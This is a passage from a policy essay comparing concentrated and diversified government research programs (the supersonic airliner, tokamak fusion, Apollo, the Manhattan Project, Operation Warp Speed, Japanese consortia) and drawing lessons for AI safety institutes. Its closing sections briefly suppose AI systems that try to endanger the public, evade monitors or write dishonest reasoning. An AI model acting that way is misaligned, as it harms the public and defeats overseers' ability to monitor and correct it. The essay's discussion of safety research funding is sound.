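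### What an agnostic program would have avoided

The FAA mostly left the aircraft's design open until the end of 1966. It set targets for speed, range and noise and let companies propose how to meet them. But it had already committed to supersonic flight, and most of the program's problems came from that choice.

| Cause of failure | If the FAA had left the wing design open for longer | If it had also left the speed open |
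|---|---|---|
| Choice of an untested wing | Probably avoided | Avoided |
| Weak economics | Still present | Probably avoided |
| Sonic boom | Still present | Avoided |
| Airport noise and fears about the upper atmosphere | Still present | Much reduced |
| Sponsors with reasons to continue | Still present | Still present |

Kennedy's stated aim was to keep the country's lead in long-range aircraft. Boeing achieved that with the 747, a subsonic airliner that didn't need the SST program. If the government had been open to any aircraft that served this aim, it might have had to spend little.

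Leaving the technology open would not have changed the sponsors' incentives. The FAA had a legal duty to promote civil aviation, the aircraft industry wanted the work, and the Air Force, whose own bomber the Kennedy administration had canceled, wanted someone to develop large supersonic aircraft. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rise and Demise* argues that Nixon valued the Clinch River breeder reactor more for its jobs and as a symbol of progress than as a commercial venture, and connects this to his support for the SST. Linda Cohen and Roger Noll later studied such pressures across a wider range of federal programs. Kennedy had set sensible conditions for stopping the SST program, but left the president to decide whether they had been met.

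## What did fusion research gain and lose by concentrating on the tokamak?

Fusion researchers had better grounds for choosing the tokamak than the planners of the American supersonic airliner had for choosing their wing, which nobody had tested at full size. A Soviet tokamak had far outperformed its rivals, and a British team then confirmed its temperature. Concentrating on the tokamak led to 25 years of rapid progress, but it also left other designs so short of money that we still don't know whether one of them would have made a better power plant.

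Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel must reach more than 100 million degrees before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and no solid container can hold it.

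### How magnets hold a plasma

A charged particle in a magnetic field spirals tightly along the field lines and can't easily cross them. In a magnetic mirror, the lines run down a straight tube and crowd together at both ends, where the stronger field turns most particles back. Particles moving almost straight along the tube still escape, so later designs, called tandem mirrors, added another mirror at each end to reduce the leak.

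Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends, but it also makes the field stronger near the hole in the middle than at the outer edge, which causes particles to drift toward the wall. Twisting the field lines around the ring, like the stripes on a candy cane, largely cancels the drift. A stellarator produces the twist with specially shaped coils outside the plasma. A tokamak has simpler coils and gets much of the twist from a large electric current flowing through the plasma.

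That current is also the tokamak's main weakness. It is hard to sustain indefinitely, and it can collapse suddenly and release the plasma's energy onto the walls. According to *Alternate Concepts for Fusion Energy*, a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the stellarator avoids both problems. Its main drawback was its intricate magnets, which became easier to design and build as computers improved.

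### The triple product

A useful plasma has to be hot, dense and well insulated. Physicists measure the insulation by the energy confinement time, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes. A plasma that holds 10 megajoules and loses 5 megawatts has a confinement time of two seconds.

The triple product multiplies density, temperature and confinement time. To see why it is useful, suppose a plasma has *n* nuclei per cubic meter at temperature *T* and confinement time *τ*. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron escapes with most of the energy, and a helium nucleus stays behind with energy *E* and heats the plasma. The plasma can keep itself hot, a condition called ignition, when this heating at least matches the losses:

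(*n*²/4) × *R* × *E* ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*

Here *R* measures how readily nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Rearranging gives *nTτ* ≥ 12*T*²/(*RE*). Physicists measure plasma temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 12 million degrees. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, *R* rises almost in proportion to *T*², so the right-hand side stays close to 3 × 10²¹. This simple version ignores the energy the plasma loses as radiation.

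The triple product has limits as a measure. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that a denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a temperature that is too low. The triple product also leaves out what a power plant would cost and how easily engineers could repair it. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) treat economics and social acceptance as equally important in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

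### The evidence for the tokamak

The leading American fusion machine of the 1960s was Princeton's Model C, a stellarator that lost its heat very quickly. At a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk, Soviet researchers announced that their T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees, with confinement times above 10 milliseconds. This was about ten times better than any other fusion machine, according to *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, a history from ITER, the international tokamak project in France.

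Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet research, suggested that British scientists come and check. A team from the Culham laboratory brought 5 tonnes of equipment to Moscow in 1969 and shone a laser through the plasma. Electrons scatter laser light and shift its color by an amount that depends on their speed, so the spread of colors shows how hot they are. By early August, the team had tested 88 bursts of plasma. Their paper in Nature, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reports temperatures of up to 1 keV and agreement with other methods wherever the two could be compared directly.

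The laser measured only the electrons. The nuclei, which do the fusing, were much cooler, at about 0.3 keV, and Wurzel and Hsu put T-3's confinement time at 3 milliseconds. Even on these lower figures, T-3's triple product was 200 times that of Model C, mostly because it held its heat 30 times as long. This was strong evidence that T-3 was a better machine than Model C, but weaker evidence that tokamaks were better than stellarators, because Model C might have been a poor stellarator. It gave no evidence about the price of electricity from either design.

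American laboratories didn't wait for the British results. Artsimovich had described T-3 on a visit to the United States, and by July 1969 Princeton and four other institutions were proposing tokamaks or similar machines, according to Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969). Princeton then converted Model C into a tokamak, the ST. It went from proposal to plasma in eight months, according to the title of a 1971 paper listed in Fusion Energy Base's *ST*. The ST soon matched T-3, and by 1972 its triple product was 12 times as high.

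Princeton's conversion was a cheap and informative trial. The United States lost its main stellarator, but a second laboratory reproduced the Soviet result before anyone spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a large tokamak.

### From the oil crisis to the record

The United States kept funding several designs in the 1970s. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future*, recalls that the magnetic fusion program received about $30 million a year in 1970 and included mirrors at Livermore and the theta pinch at Los Alamos. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government asked what fusion could deliver and when. At a meeting in late 1974, officials told the laboratories to propose a major machine costing no more than $100 million.

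Princeton proposed a tokamak that aimed only at breakeven, the point where fusion produces as much power as the heating system puts in. Oak Ridge had studied one that aimed at ignition, but it would have cost far more. Princeton's design became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which eventually cost more than $300 million, partly because of inflation. By the end of the decade, the magnetic fusion budget had passed $300 million a year, and Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had approved large tokamaks of their own.

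The table compares the best tokamak and the best stellarator at several dates, using figures from Wurzel and Hsu. It scales triple products so that T-3's equals 1.

| Year | Best tokamak so far | Best stellarator so far | Tokamak's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3: 1 | Model C: 0.005 | 200 times |
| 1980 | Alcator A: 1,200 | W7-A: 43 | 28 times |
| 1995 | TFTR: 39,500 | W7-A: 43 | 920 times |
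| 2002 | TFTR: 39,500 | W7-AS: 750 | 53 times |
| 2017 | TFTR: 39,500 | W7-X: 3,100 | 13 times |

The compilation doesn't include every experiment, so the leads are approximate. But tokamaks clearly progressed, with their best triple product doubling about every 20 months between 1969 and 1995.

Progress on this measure then stopped. TFTR never reached breakeven, and its triple product was still the tokamak record in 2025. Europe's large tokamak, JET, produced a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy in a single experiment in 2023, but this was 37% of the energy used to heat the plasma. JET's researchers were mainly preparing for ITER, not trying to set a record for gain.

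### The mirror machine that never ran

In the late 1970s Livermore began building a large magnetic mirror, which it later redesigned as a tandem mirror and renamed the Mirror Fusion Test Facility-B (MFTF-B). According to the laboratory's own history, *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*, the machine cost $372 million and had the world's largest set of superconducting magnets and a vacuum vessel 58 meters long. Livermore dedicated it on February 21, 1986, but the Energy Department mothballed it almost immediately, and it was never switched on.

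The energy secretary blamed the federal deficit in a letter congratulating the laboratory. Running the machine would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The science had also become less promising, because smaller mirrors had given disappointing results during the last two years of construction. In 1984, one of them, TMX-U, had a triple product about one-seventieth of what T-3 had achieved 15 years earlier.

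People who were involved disagree about whether the mirror lost to the tokamak on performance. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that the Department of Energy had dropped the mirror in favor of more promising tokamaks. A former tokamak physicist writes in LastTechAge's *The MFTF-B story* (2013) that a competition on performance "never happened". The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the mirror machine MFTF-B never operated, so it provided no evidence for or against mirrors.

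The decision to build at that size is harder to defend than the decision to stop. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* quotes Edwin Kintner, a senior fusion official, who wanted "these tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders". Competition was a sensible aim, but Livermore tested the tandem design in an $11 million machine and then moved straight to one that cost more than 30 times as much. A medium-sized mirror might have exposed the same problems for less money and left enough to run it.

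The Office of Technology Assessment lists six smaller American machines of other designs that the government canceled, closed early or ran on reduced budgets. Together they cost $108 million to build, less than a third of what MFTF-B cost. One was a stellarator at Oak Ridge that opened around 1990 and closed in 1994 because of budget constraints, not poor performance.

The Energy Department admitted in its 1993 budget request that lack of money had made it "prematurely narrow its focus to the tokamak concept". Researchers got the impression that they shouldn't propose anything else. The department reasoned that a successful small experiment would need a larger one next, and there would be no money for it. In 1994 its competition for new concepts received about $1.2 million, less than half a percent of the fusion budget.

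This narrowing differed from the one in 1969. Conn recounts that the government had also rejected a large theta pinch earlier, after discouraging experiments. By the early 1990s, officials were closing machines before they could learn much from them.

### One very large experiment

ITER is the successor to TFTR and JET. The European Union, China, Russia, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India are building it in southern France. Its designers want it to produce ten times as much fusion power as the plasma receives in heating, and to reach a triple product about nine times TFTR's record.

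Larger tokamaks generally hold their heat longer, so ITER is very large and expensive. The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's share of the cost alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Japan's Large Helical Device, one of the biggest stellarators, cost about $1 billion in the 1990s. Even if such a machine now cost three times as much, Europe's contribution to ITER could pay for about eight of them.

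ITER's current official schedule, the 2024 baseline, has research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039, 44 years after TFTR set its record. In November 2026 workers lowered the seventh of the reactor chamber's nine sections into place, and assembly was six months ahead of the baseline, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026). The last two sections should follow by mid-2027.

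It is hard to show how much money ITER took from other designs. ITER can't explain the American closures of the 1980s and early 1990s, which came well before governments agreed in 2006 to build it. Some governments also joined for diplomatic reasons and might otherwise have spent the money outside fusion. But a government that has promised billions to one project over decades has less left for other experiments, and cost overruns reduce that further.

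ITER's designers also settled many engineering choices before newer superconductors made much stronger magnets possible. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems designed its SPARC tokamak around these magnets. Wurzel and Hsu project that SPARC's triple product would be more than 80% of ITER's, although its plasma ring has less than a third of ITER's radius. They list SPARC for 2027. If SPARC comes close to those figures, committing to one very large tokamak will look like a more serious mistake than committing to tokamaks in general.

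### The return of other designs

Germany kept working on stellarators. Wendelstein 7-X (W7-X), in Greifswald, started up in 2015 with magnets shaped by computer to reduce heat loss. In 2017 its triple product was similar to that of some medium-sized tokamaks. In May 2025 its operators held a high triple product for 43 seconds, a record for plasmas lasting that long. A power plant would have to run for months, and stellarators should have an advantage in long runs. n-tv's *Ziel Fusionskraftwerk* (2026) reports that work at Greifswald was picking up again in October 2026.

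Private investors revived a wider range of designs. Wurzel and Hsu found in 2021 that most fusion companies had chosen approaches with weaker results than the tokamak because they expected those approaches to lead to cheaper or more acceptable power plants. Proxima Fusion in Germany is developing a stellarator based on W7-X. Realta Fusion, which has its roots at the University of Wisconsin, is developing a magnetic mirror, a design the US government abandoned in 1986.

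Many of these companies are still far behind. TAE Technologies holds its plasma in a magnetic field created largely by currents in the plasma, and its best published triple product is close to the ST's in 1972. Zap Energy squeezes a thin column of plasma with a strong current and has reached a triple product about five times as high as TAE's. MindLounge's *Warum die Kernfusion jedes Jahr einen „Durchbruch“ feiert* (2026) reports that the Canadian company General Fusion announced a plasma of more than 1 keV in October 2026. The British team measured about the same temperature for T-3's electrons in 1969.

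General Fusion plans to heat its plasma by compressing it, so it doesn't need to hold the plasma as long as a tokamak would. In an earlier test, the plasma became much denser but barely hotter, because heat escaped faster than the machine could compress the plasma. The new result is therefore progress by the company's own standards, but it doesn't yet show that the approach can compete with the tokamak.

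The US government now supports this variety directly. In 2023 the Energy Department chose eight companies for its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, with $46 million for the first 18 months. Two were building tokamaks, two stellarators, two laser systems, one a mirror and one a pinch like Zap's. The companies agree on technical and business milestones with the department and receive money only after meeting them. They have to raise much of their funding elsewhere, so the program depends partly on which designs investors like.

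Europe is also becoming more open to designs other than the tokamak. Feore reports that the European Commission's fusion strategy of December 2, 2026, favors no particular technology. The strategy aims to have rules and financing ready by 2034 for companies that want to build commercial plants, but sets no date for producing electricity.

### Did concentration speed up fusion or delay it?

Supporters of concentration can point to the record from 1969 to 1995. Designers of each new tokamak used measurements from earlier ones, and laboratories in many countries could compare results and share methods for heating plasma. A machine like TFTR would have been impossible if officials had divided its budget among ten designs. The program also had a credible design to propose when the oil crisis made money available.

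But the American budget rose at least tenfold during the 1970s, so we can't separate the effect of concentration from the effect of the extra money. Much of the progress also came while the United States was still funding mirrors and pinches. The history is good evidence for backing a leading design heavily, but much weaker evidence for closing nearly all the other programs.

Critics can point to the stellarator, whose best triple product fell much further behind while governments were building large tokamaks, then caught up considerably after Germany and Japan built large stellarators. This suggests that part of the tokamak's lead came from spending, as lock-in theory would predict. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise thought other designs' weaker results might be due to "a lack of follow-through". It also warned that tokamaks could make unattractive power plants because they were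 complex, costly to build and economical only at large sizes.

However, the same office found no design that looked better than the tokamak. Researchers knew the tokamak's faults because they had studied it thoroughly, and other designs probably had undiscovered faults. Money alone could not have produced W7-X in 1975, because its magnets depended on later computers. Concentrating on the tokamak may have delayed good stellarators by about ten years, but probably not by the whole period since 1969.

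Laser fusion complicates both arguments. In December 2022 an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in Livermore was the first in any laboratory to release more fusion energy than was delivered to the fuel target, and in 2025 the facility reached a gain of about four. The US nuclear weapons program paid for the facility, so it survived without competing for the magnetic fusion budget. The approach that received the most money from energy budgets was therefore not the first to reach breakeven. This doesn't show that lasers will produce cheaper electricity, because a practical laser plant would need a gain of perhaps 100, compared with about 20 for a magnetic one.

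Comparing tokamaks and stellarators with similar plasma volumes, heating power and running times would give better evidence. If stellarators did about as well, the old difference in triple products would mostly reflect money and size. SPARC and ITER will show whether tokamaks can control a plasma that largely heats itself without damaging disruptions. The cost and reliability of the first power plants will matter most. If a stellarator or mirror proves clearly cheaper, and engineers could have built it with the magnets and computers of the 1990s, the closures of that decade caused a long delay. If it depends on more recent technology, the delay they caused was much shorter. And if tokamaks produce the cheapest electricity, the main mistake may have been to build one so large that its most important results took more than 40 years.

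## How much can these four programs prove?

The four programs show several ways a technical commitment can go wrong, but not how often this happens. There are only four, they ran into different problems, and three are well known largely because they disappointed people.

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | American SST | Tokamak fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of commitment | Paradigm (logic programming), with machines to match | Goal and schedule for a whole field, with expert systems in every application | Supersonic flight, then one design and supplier | Architecture |
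| Share of the field's funding | Probably most of logic programming; about 0.3% of Japanese electronics research | Probably large in American AI research, small in computing | Up to 90% of American development costs | Most magnetic fusion spending by the early 1990s |
| Evidence at the time of choice | Two years of committee study, but no large parallel logic machine | Promising research on the parts, little on how they would fit together | A swing wing on a much smaller aircraft, and a discouraging market study | Results far ahead of rivals, which a foreign team checked |
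| Reversibility | Language changed within a few years; machines had one use | Easy for single computers, hard for the applications | Wing replaced in 1968, speed fixed until the end | Easy in 1969, very hard once ITER began |
| Main cause of the outcome | General-purpose machines improved faster | The parts did not connect | Too small a market | Good performance and heavy funding, in unknown proportions |
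| What survived | Portable software and trained researchers | Speech recognition, Navy planning software, work on parallel computing | Data on sonic booms, but no aircraft | The best-developed fusion design |

Each program needed a different remedy, and only the one for fusion amounts to backing several approaches. Fusion researchers needed more money for alternatives to the tokamak. ICOT needed software that ran on other people's computers, DARPA needed research that was ready before the applications depended on it, and the FAA needed customers.

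Two of the cases also do not clearly show failed commitment. DARPA had 23 computer designs in development at once, so it was hardly committed in hardware. The tokamak may not have failed, since no other magnetic design has matched its results.

In all four programs, the technical tests didn't measure what the funders ultimately wanted. This was true of ICOT's inference speed, Lockheed's simulated flights and the tokamak's triple product. Similarly, a flying SST prototype would not have shown that airlines could make money with it.

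### The missing successes

The main objection to learning from these cases is that people remember and study them because their results were disappointing. Suppose governments had made 100 large technical commitments. A historian could have written about the same four failures whether 20 or 80 of the commitments had failed, so we can learn almost nothing from these cases about how often such commitments fail.

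Even with a reliable failure rate for commitments, an official would also need to know how often portfolios fail. A portfolio that spreads its money too thinly may produce a few inconclusive papers and then end without anyone writing its history. Successful commitments are also easy to overlook, because once an approach has worked, people forget that choosing it was a gamble.

A single case, even an atypical one, can still refute a general claim. The SST refutes the claim that a government will stop a program once its own published conditions for stopping are met. Either kind of case, typical or not, can also show how a failure happened, which helps an official check whether the same thing could happen to her program.

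### One commitment and two portfolios that worked

In 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the moon by the end of the decade, and NASA considered three ways to do it. It could send one large spacecraft straight to the surface and back, which would take an enormous new rocket. It could launch the spacecraft in parts and join them in orbit around the Earth. Or it could leave the main spacecraft in orbit around the moon and send down a small lander, which would then fly back up to meet it. This last method, lunar orbit rendezvous, needed only one Saturn V rocket, because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home could stay in lunar orbit. But nobody had ever brought two spacecraft together in orbit, and a failure near the moon would kill the crew.

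NASA committed to lunar orbit rendezvous in July 1962, over the objections of Kennedy's science adviser, and built no lander for the other methods. Apollo cost about $25 billion and put crews on the moon six times between 1969 and 1972. NASA had reduced the risk of this commitment in two ways. The Saturn V would also have suited a mission assembled in Earth orbit, so NASA could have changed methods early on without starting a new rocket. The separate Gemini program also practiced rendezvous near the Earth, first succeeding in December 1965, more than three years before the first landing. The FAA never ran a comparable test of the swing wing.

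The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took the opposite approach. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports that by 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate the form of uranium usable in a bomb. The project eventually used three of them and also made plutonium, the other possible bomb fuel. Wartime costs came to about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The Federation of American Scientists attributes around 80% of the cost to the two sites that made the materials and 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory, the center of the scientific research. The project therefore ran its parallel approaches in the most expensive part of the work. By November 1942, its leaders had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production.

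This approach cost more than the comparison of prototypes that economists usually recommend. It made sense because American leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first and would pay almost anything to avoid delay. Lenfle notes that Nelson himself recommended more background research before development when time mattered less. RAND's economists also found that the benefit of another parallel trial falls rapidly after three or four.

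Both materials worked, plutonium in the first bomb test and the Nagasaki bomb, and uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. Plutonium alone would have been enough to produce a bomb by July 1945, but nobody could have known that in 1942. The uranium methods were more valuable together than separately. By 1945 one plant enriched the uranium slightly, a second enriched it further and a third completed the enrichment. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects don't have to pick one winner, because they can also combine approaches or add new ones along the way. Few managers seem comfortable with this. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and a colleague as saying that experienced project managers "react with distaste" when they hear how the project really worked.

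Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, divided its money more systematically. Its officials planned to support four vaccine platforms (general methods of making a vaccine) and ended up with two candidates on each of three, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office. The three were mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a protein from the virus; vector vaccines, which deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus; and protein vaccines, which contain the protein itself.

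GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that by March 14, 2021, the government had obligated at least $20 billion and regulators had authorized three of the six vaccines. The first two, both mRNA vaccines, were about 95% effective and arrived less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. But production fell behind the program's original goal of 300 million doses.

Backing only the protein platform would have delayed vaccines by more than a year, unless companies had brought out the others without the program's help. Pfizer might well have done so, because the government agreed to buy its doses but did not pay to develop its vaccine. Officials could have made a respectable case for choosing protein alone, since it was the only one of the three platforms with a record in licensed vaccines, including those for hepatitis B. But by late March 2021 neither protein vaccine had American authorization,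 and Sanofi's had not started its final trials. Novavax's was authorized in July 2022.

The portfolio was also less varied than it looks. All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, they could all have failed.

| Program | Options considered | Options kept | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's route to the moon | Three | One | About $25 billion for all of Apollo | Six landings, 1969–72 |
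| Manhattan Project's bomb materials | Seven ways to separate uranium, plus plutonium | Three ways to separate uranium, plus plutonium | About $2 billion for the whole project, in 1945 dollars | Bombs from both materials in 1945 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Four platforms | Six vaccines on three platforms | At least $20 billion by March 2021 | Three vaccines authorized by then |

These programs are famous because they worked, so they are biased in the opposite direction from the first four and can't be used to estimate a success rate either. But they rule out the simple claims that governments can't commit successfully and that parallel funding is wasteful.

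They also had goals that people could test directly. Anyone could see whether a crew had landed on the moon and returned. In Pfizer's main trial, 8 vaccinated volunteers got COVID-19, compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. Testable goals may explain the difference between these three successes and the disappointments better than the number of approaches does. But a pattern in seven cases, found after the results were known, is weak evidence. The three successes also had urgent political support and budgets that few other programs could match, which might explain their success just as well.

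### Evidence from larger samples

A better study would include many programs and choose them without regard to their results. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) goes some way toward this with detailed histories of six federal attempts to develop commercial technology: the SST, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. In Michaud's interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen said that only the satellites had clearly repaid the investment. She considered solar cells a technical success and the other four programs failures.

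Four failures among six large commercial programs don't give a reliable failure rate, because the sample is small and wasn't drawn at random. Two of the six, the SST and the breeder reactor, have already been used as evidence here, so the study is only partly independent of the other cases. The verdicts can also change with time. When Cohen spoke, solar power was still a small industry. Solar panels now make up most of the new generating capacity the world installs each year, although much of the credit belongs to later programs in other countries.

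Cohen's definition of failure is more useful than the count. She thinks the four programs failed because officials didn't change them after getting discouraging results. In her view, a program can succeed even if its product never sells, because a government pays to learn whether something will work. The plan for breeder reactors assumed that demand for electricity would grow fast, that uranium was scarce and that ordinary reactors would keep selling well. By 1975 all three assumptions had proved wrong, but the government kept trying to build the Clinch River plant for another eight years. As its cost rose, officials cut the smaller research projects that might have produced better breeders later. The space shuttle's cost overruns also took money from space science.

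Officials persist partly for political reasons. Clinch River had subcontractors all over the country, so many members of Congress had a reason to protect it. Cohen adds that researchers learn to propose large projects because small ones are easy to cancel. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that supporters of a program may avoid letting individual projects fail because opponents could use each failure as evidence against the whole program. This would make even a portfolio hard to run properly, since its managers have to end the losing projects. Cohen suggests separating the budgets for science and for technology development so that a large construction project can't so easily consume the research money.

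The best statistical evidence comes from Japan, where the government organized consortia of companies to research a chosen technology together. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) uses data on about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. The sample was drawn from a nearly complete list of such projects, so it should include forgotten consortia as well as famous ones. The Japanese Patent Office helped the economists match each consortium's goals to patent categories. They then counted the members' patent applications in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar companies outside it.

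The estimated effect depends heavily on the method. One model implies that members produced about 63% more patents than other companies in the year a consortium began, even after adjusting for their earlier patents. The joint research had hardly started by then, so much of that difference probably reflects which companies joined. A stricter model compares each company's patenting in a field with its own record there, which removes lasting differences between companies. By this method, joining increased patents by only about 5%. An earlier study by the same economists, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), produced similar estimates. In most of its models, each additional consortium a company belonged to in a given year was associated with about 2% to 5% more American patents.

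Consortium members gained more when they worked in similar technologies and when the research was basic. Branstetter and Sakakibara surveyed participants about how basic each project was. By a rough calculation from their estimates, members' patents grew about a third more when a project was one standard deviation more basic than average. This finding rests on survey answers about a few dozen consortia, so it is less certain than the number of companies in the data might suggest. The amount spent made little difference. They think a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but they acknowledge that their spending data were poor, which could also explain the result.

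These studies don't settle whether to commit, because they didn't measure whether a consortium backed one technical approach or several. Companies with similar patents can still try quite different methods. Patent counts also miss much of the value of an unusual breakthrough, and a few breakthroughs may account for most of the benefit of public research. The average consortium's budget was only 9.6 billion yen, less than a fifth of what the Fifth Generation project spent. Japanese consortia seem to have worked best in basic research, which gives some support to Nakamura and Shibuya's view that ICOT should count as basic research. But the results are also a reason not to expect large average gains from any program of this kind.

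### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bugos meant the SST's lessons for projects that take a long time to develop, put enormous amounts of money at risk and take a long time to produce any return. A national computing center may need a lot of money, but researchers can use it as soon as it opens. A two-year grant to study how neural networks work internally meets none of these conditions. Much of what governments do about AI safety is therefore easier to change than an airliner or a fusion reactor, and a mistake costs less.

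Private spending is another large difference. The American government paid for almost all of the SST, so the project ended when Congress stopped funding it. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, nearly all of it on deep learning, so a public program that dropped deep learning would hardly affect the field. A program that backs deep learning likewise adds little to it, while one that backs a neglected alternative could easily be that alternative's largest funder. Private money doesn't make public commitments safe, however. ICOT was also tiny compared with the industry around it, and the industry's progress made ICOT's machines obsolete.

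Researchers can also change software much faster than Boeing could change a wing, and they can often run the same safety test on a new model the week it comes out. But software becomes harder to change when it depends on particular equipment, as ICOT found when it tried to move its large programs to ordinary computers. People are slower still to change. Updating the software doesn't reverse the commitment of a student who has spent five years learning to interpret one kind of network.

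In addition, deep learning already works. It has products and an enormous number of users, whereas logic programming in 1981 was a promising idea. Of the historical cases, the closest is the tokamak after 1969, when it had pulled well ahead of rival designs. Deep learning has gone further, since no tokamak has ever generated electricity for sale. Committing to deep learning is therefore much more reasonable than Japan's commitment to logic programming was. However, this evidence is about what the systems can do, and a model's skill at programming doesn't show that anyone can make it safe.

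The last difference, that safety research has no market test, makes the problem harder. Airlines could decline to reserve the SST and manufacturers could ignore ICOT's software, but nobody buys an interpretability method in quite that way. Companies that do pay for safety work may want reassurance more than bad news. Waiting for results doesn't help much either. If an AI system causes no disaster for five years, the safety research may have worked, or the system may never have been dangerous. A poor research agenda could therefore last a long time without anything exposing it.

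### Lessons that still apply

It is still good advice to test the most doubtful assumption before spending most of the money, as NASA did with rendezvous and Princeton did by converting its stellarator. In AI safety, officials can't count on customers or a laboratory abroad to run the test, so they need to pay for one themselves. They should also decide in advance which result would change their minds, because an ambiguous result is easy to explain away.

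The decision to stop should belong to people who don't depend on the program. Kennedy's conditions for the SST didn't ensure this. The case for an independent decision is stronger in safety research than it was for airliners, because the four failed programs Cohen studied continued even after clear bad news, and a safety program may never get news that clear.

Small research budgets need protection from large projects. Clinch River, the space shuttle and fusion all show how rising construction costs can displace cheaper work. The same could happen to a program that funds a computing center and research grants from one budget, even if the computers are a good purchase.

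The question of what could make every approach fail at once matters as much for AI as for vaccines. Approaches that share an assumption can all fail together if it is wrong, which follows from probability and doesn't depend on any historical case. A portfolio of safety methods that all assume a model's written reasoning is honest has the same weakness as six vaccines with one target, and there is less evidence for that assumption than for the vaccine target.

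Japan's logic machines and DARPA's Lisp machines lost to ordinary processors because manufacturers sold ordinary processors in huge numbers and kept improving them. Accelerators are specialized too, but they now have that same advantage. The old cases are therefore a reason to avoid buying equipment outside the mass market, but not a reason to avoid accelerators.

Eads and Nelson's warning against choosing commercial products applies least. A safety institute has nothing to sell, and companies may have little reason to pay for its research even if it is useful, because much of the benefit goes to other people. That is a reason for public funding, but it doesn't help an institute choose which research to fund.

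## Should public safety institutes choose a research agenda?

Safety institutes usually present their agendas as lists of dangers and say little about what kind of AI would cause them. Britain's AI Security Institute works on six: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, other crime, AI systems that act harmfully without human oversight, damage to the economy and society, and manipulation of people. The institute could keep every item even if some other technology replaced deep learning. It also calls the agenda a "snapshot in time" and expects the list of risks to change.

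The American institute has a narrower list. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to test companies' models under voluntary agreements, and to assess foreign models. At Canada's institute, which opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, the government picks the topics for some projects and researchers propose their own for others.

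### An open call for alignment research

The British institute's most open program is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two problems applicants can choose from: how to stop AI systems from endangering the public even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The two complement each other, because a good monitor might still catch a system whose training had gone wrong.

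The institute chose a subject for research but stayed about as neutral as a funder can among approaches to it. It arranged its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a specialist in learning theory or cognitive science could go straight to the relevant part. It told applicants that an entry's length didn't indicate its importance, and it invited projects that its list didn't cover.

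The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its announcement of the results. In February 2026 it awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, or about one applicant in 13. The institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at over £27 million for over 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. If a researcher costs £130,000 a year with overheads, the average grant of about £450,000 pays for three or four years of one person's work, which is enough to prove a theorem or run a psychology experiment but not to train large models.

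OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), charities and public bodies, among them ARIA, a British research funder whose own Safeguarded AI program aims at mathematical guarantees of safety. There is no public evidence that the companies steered the grants toward their own interests, but some of their help is more useful to some applicants than to others. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the project included £5 million in AWS cloud credits, and grantees could also get credits for using commercial models over the internet. These credits are of little use to a mathematician who wants to prove something about every possible learning system.

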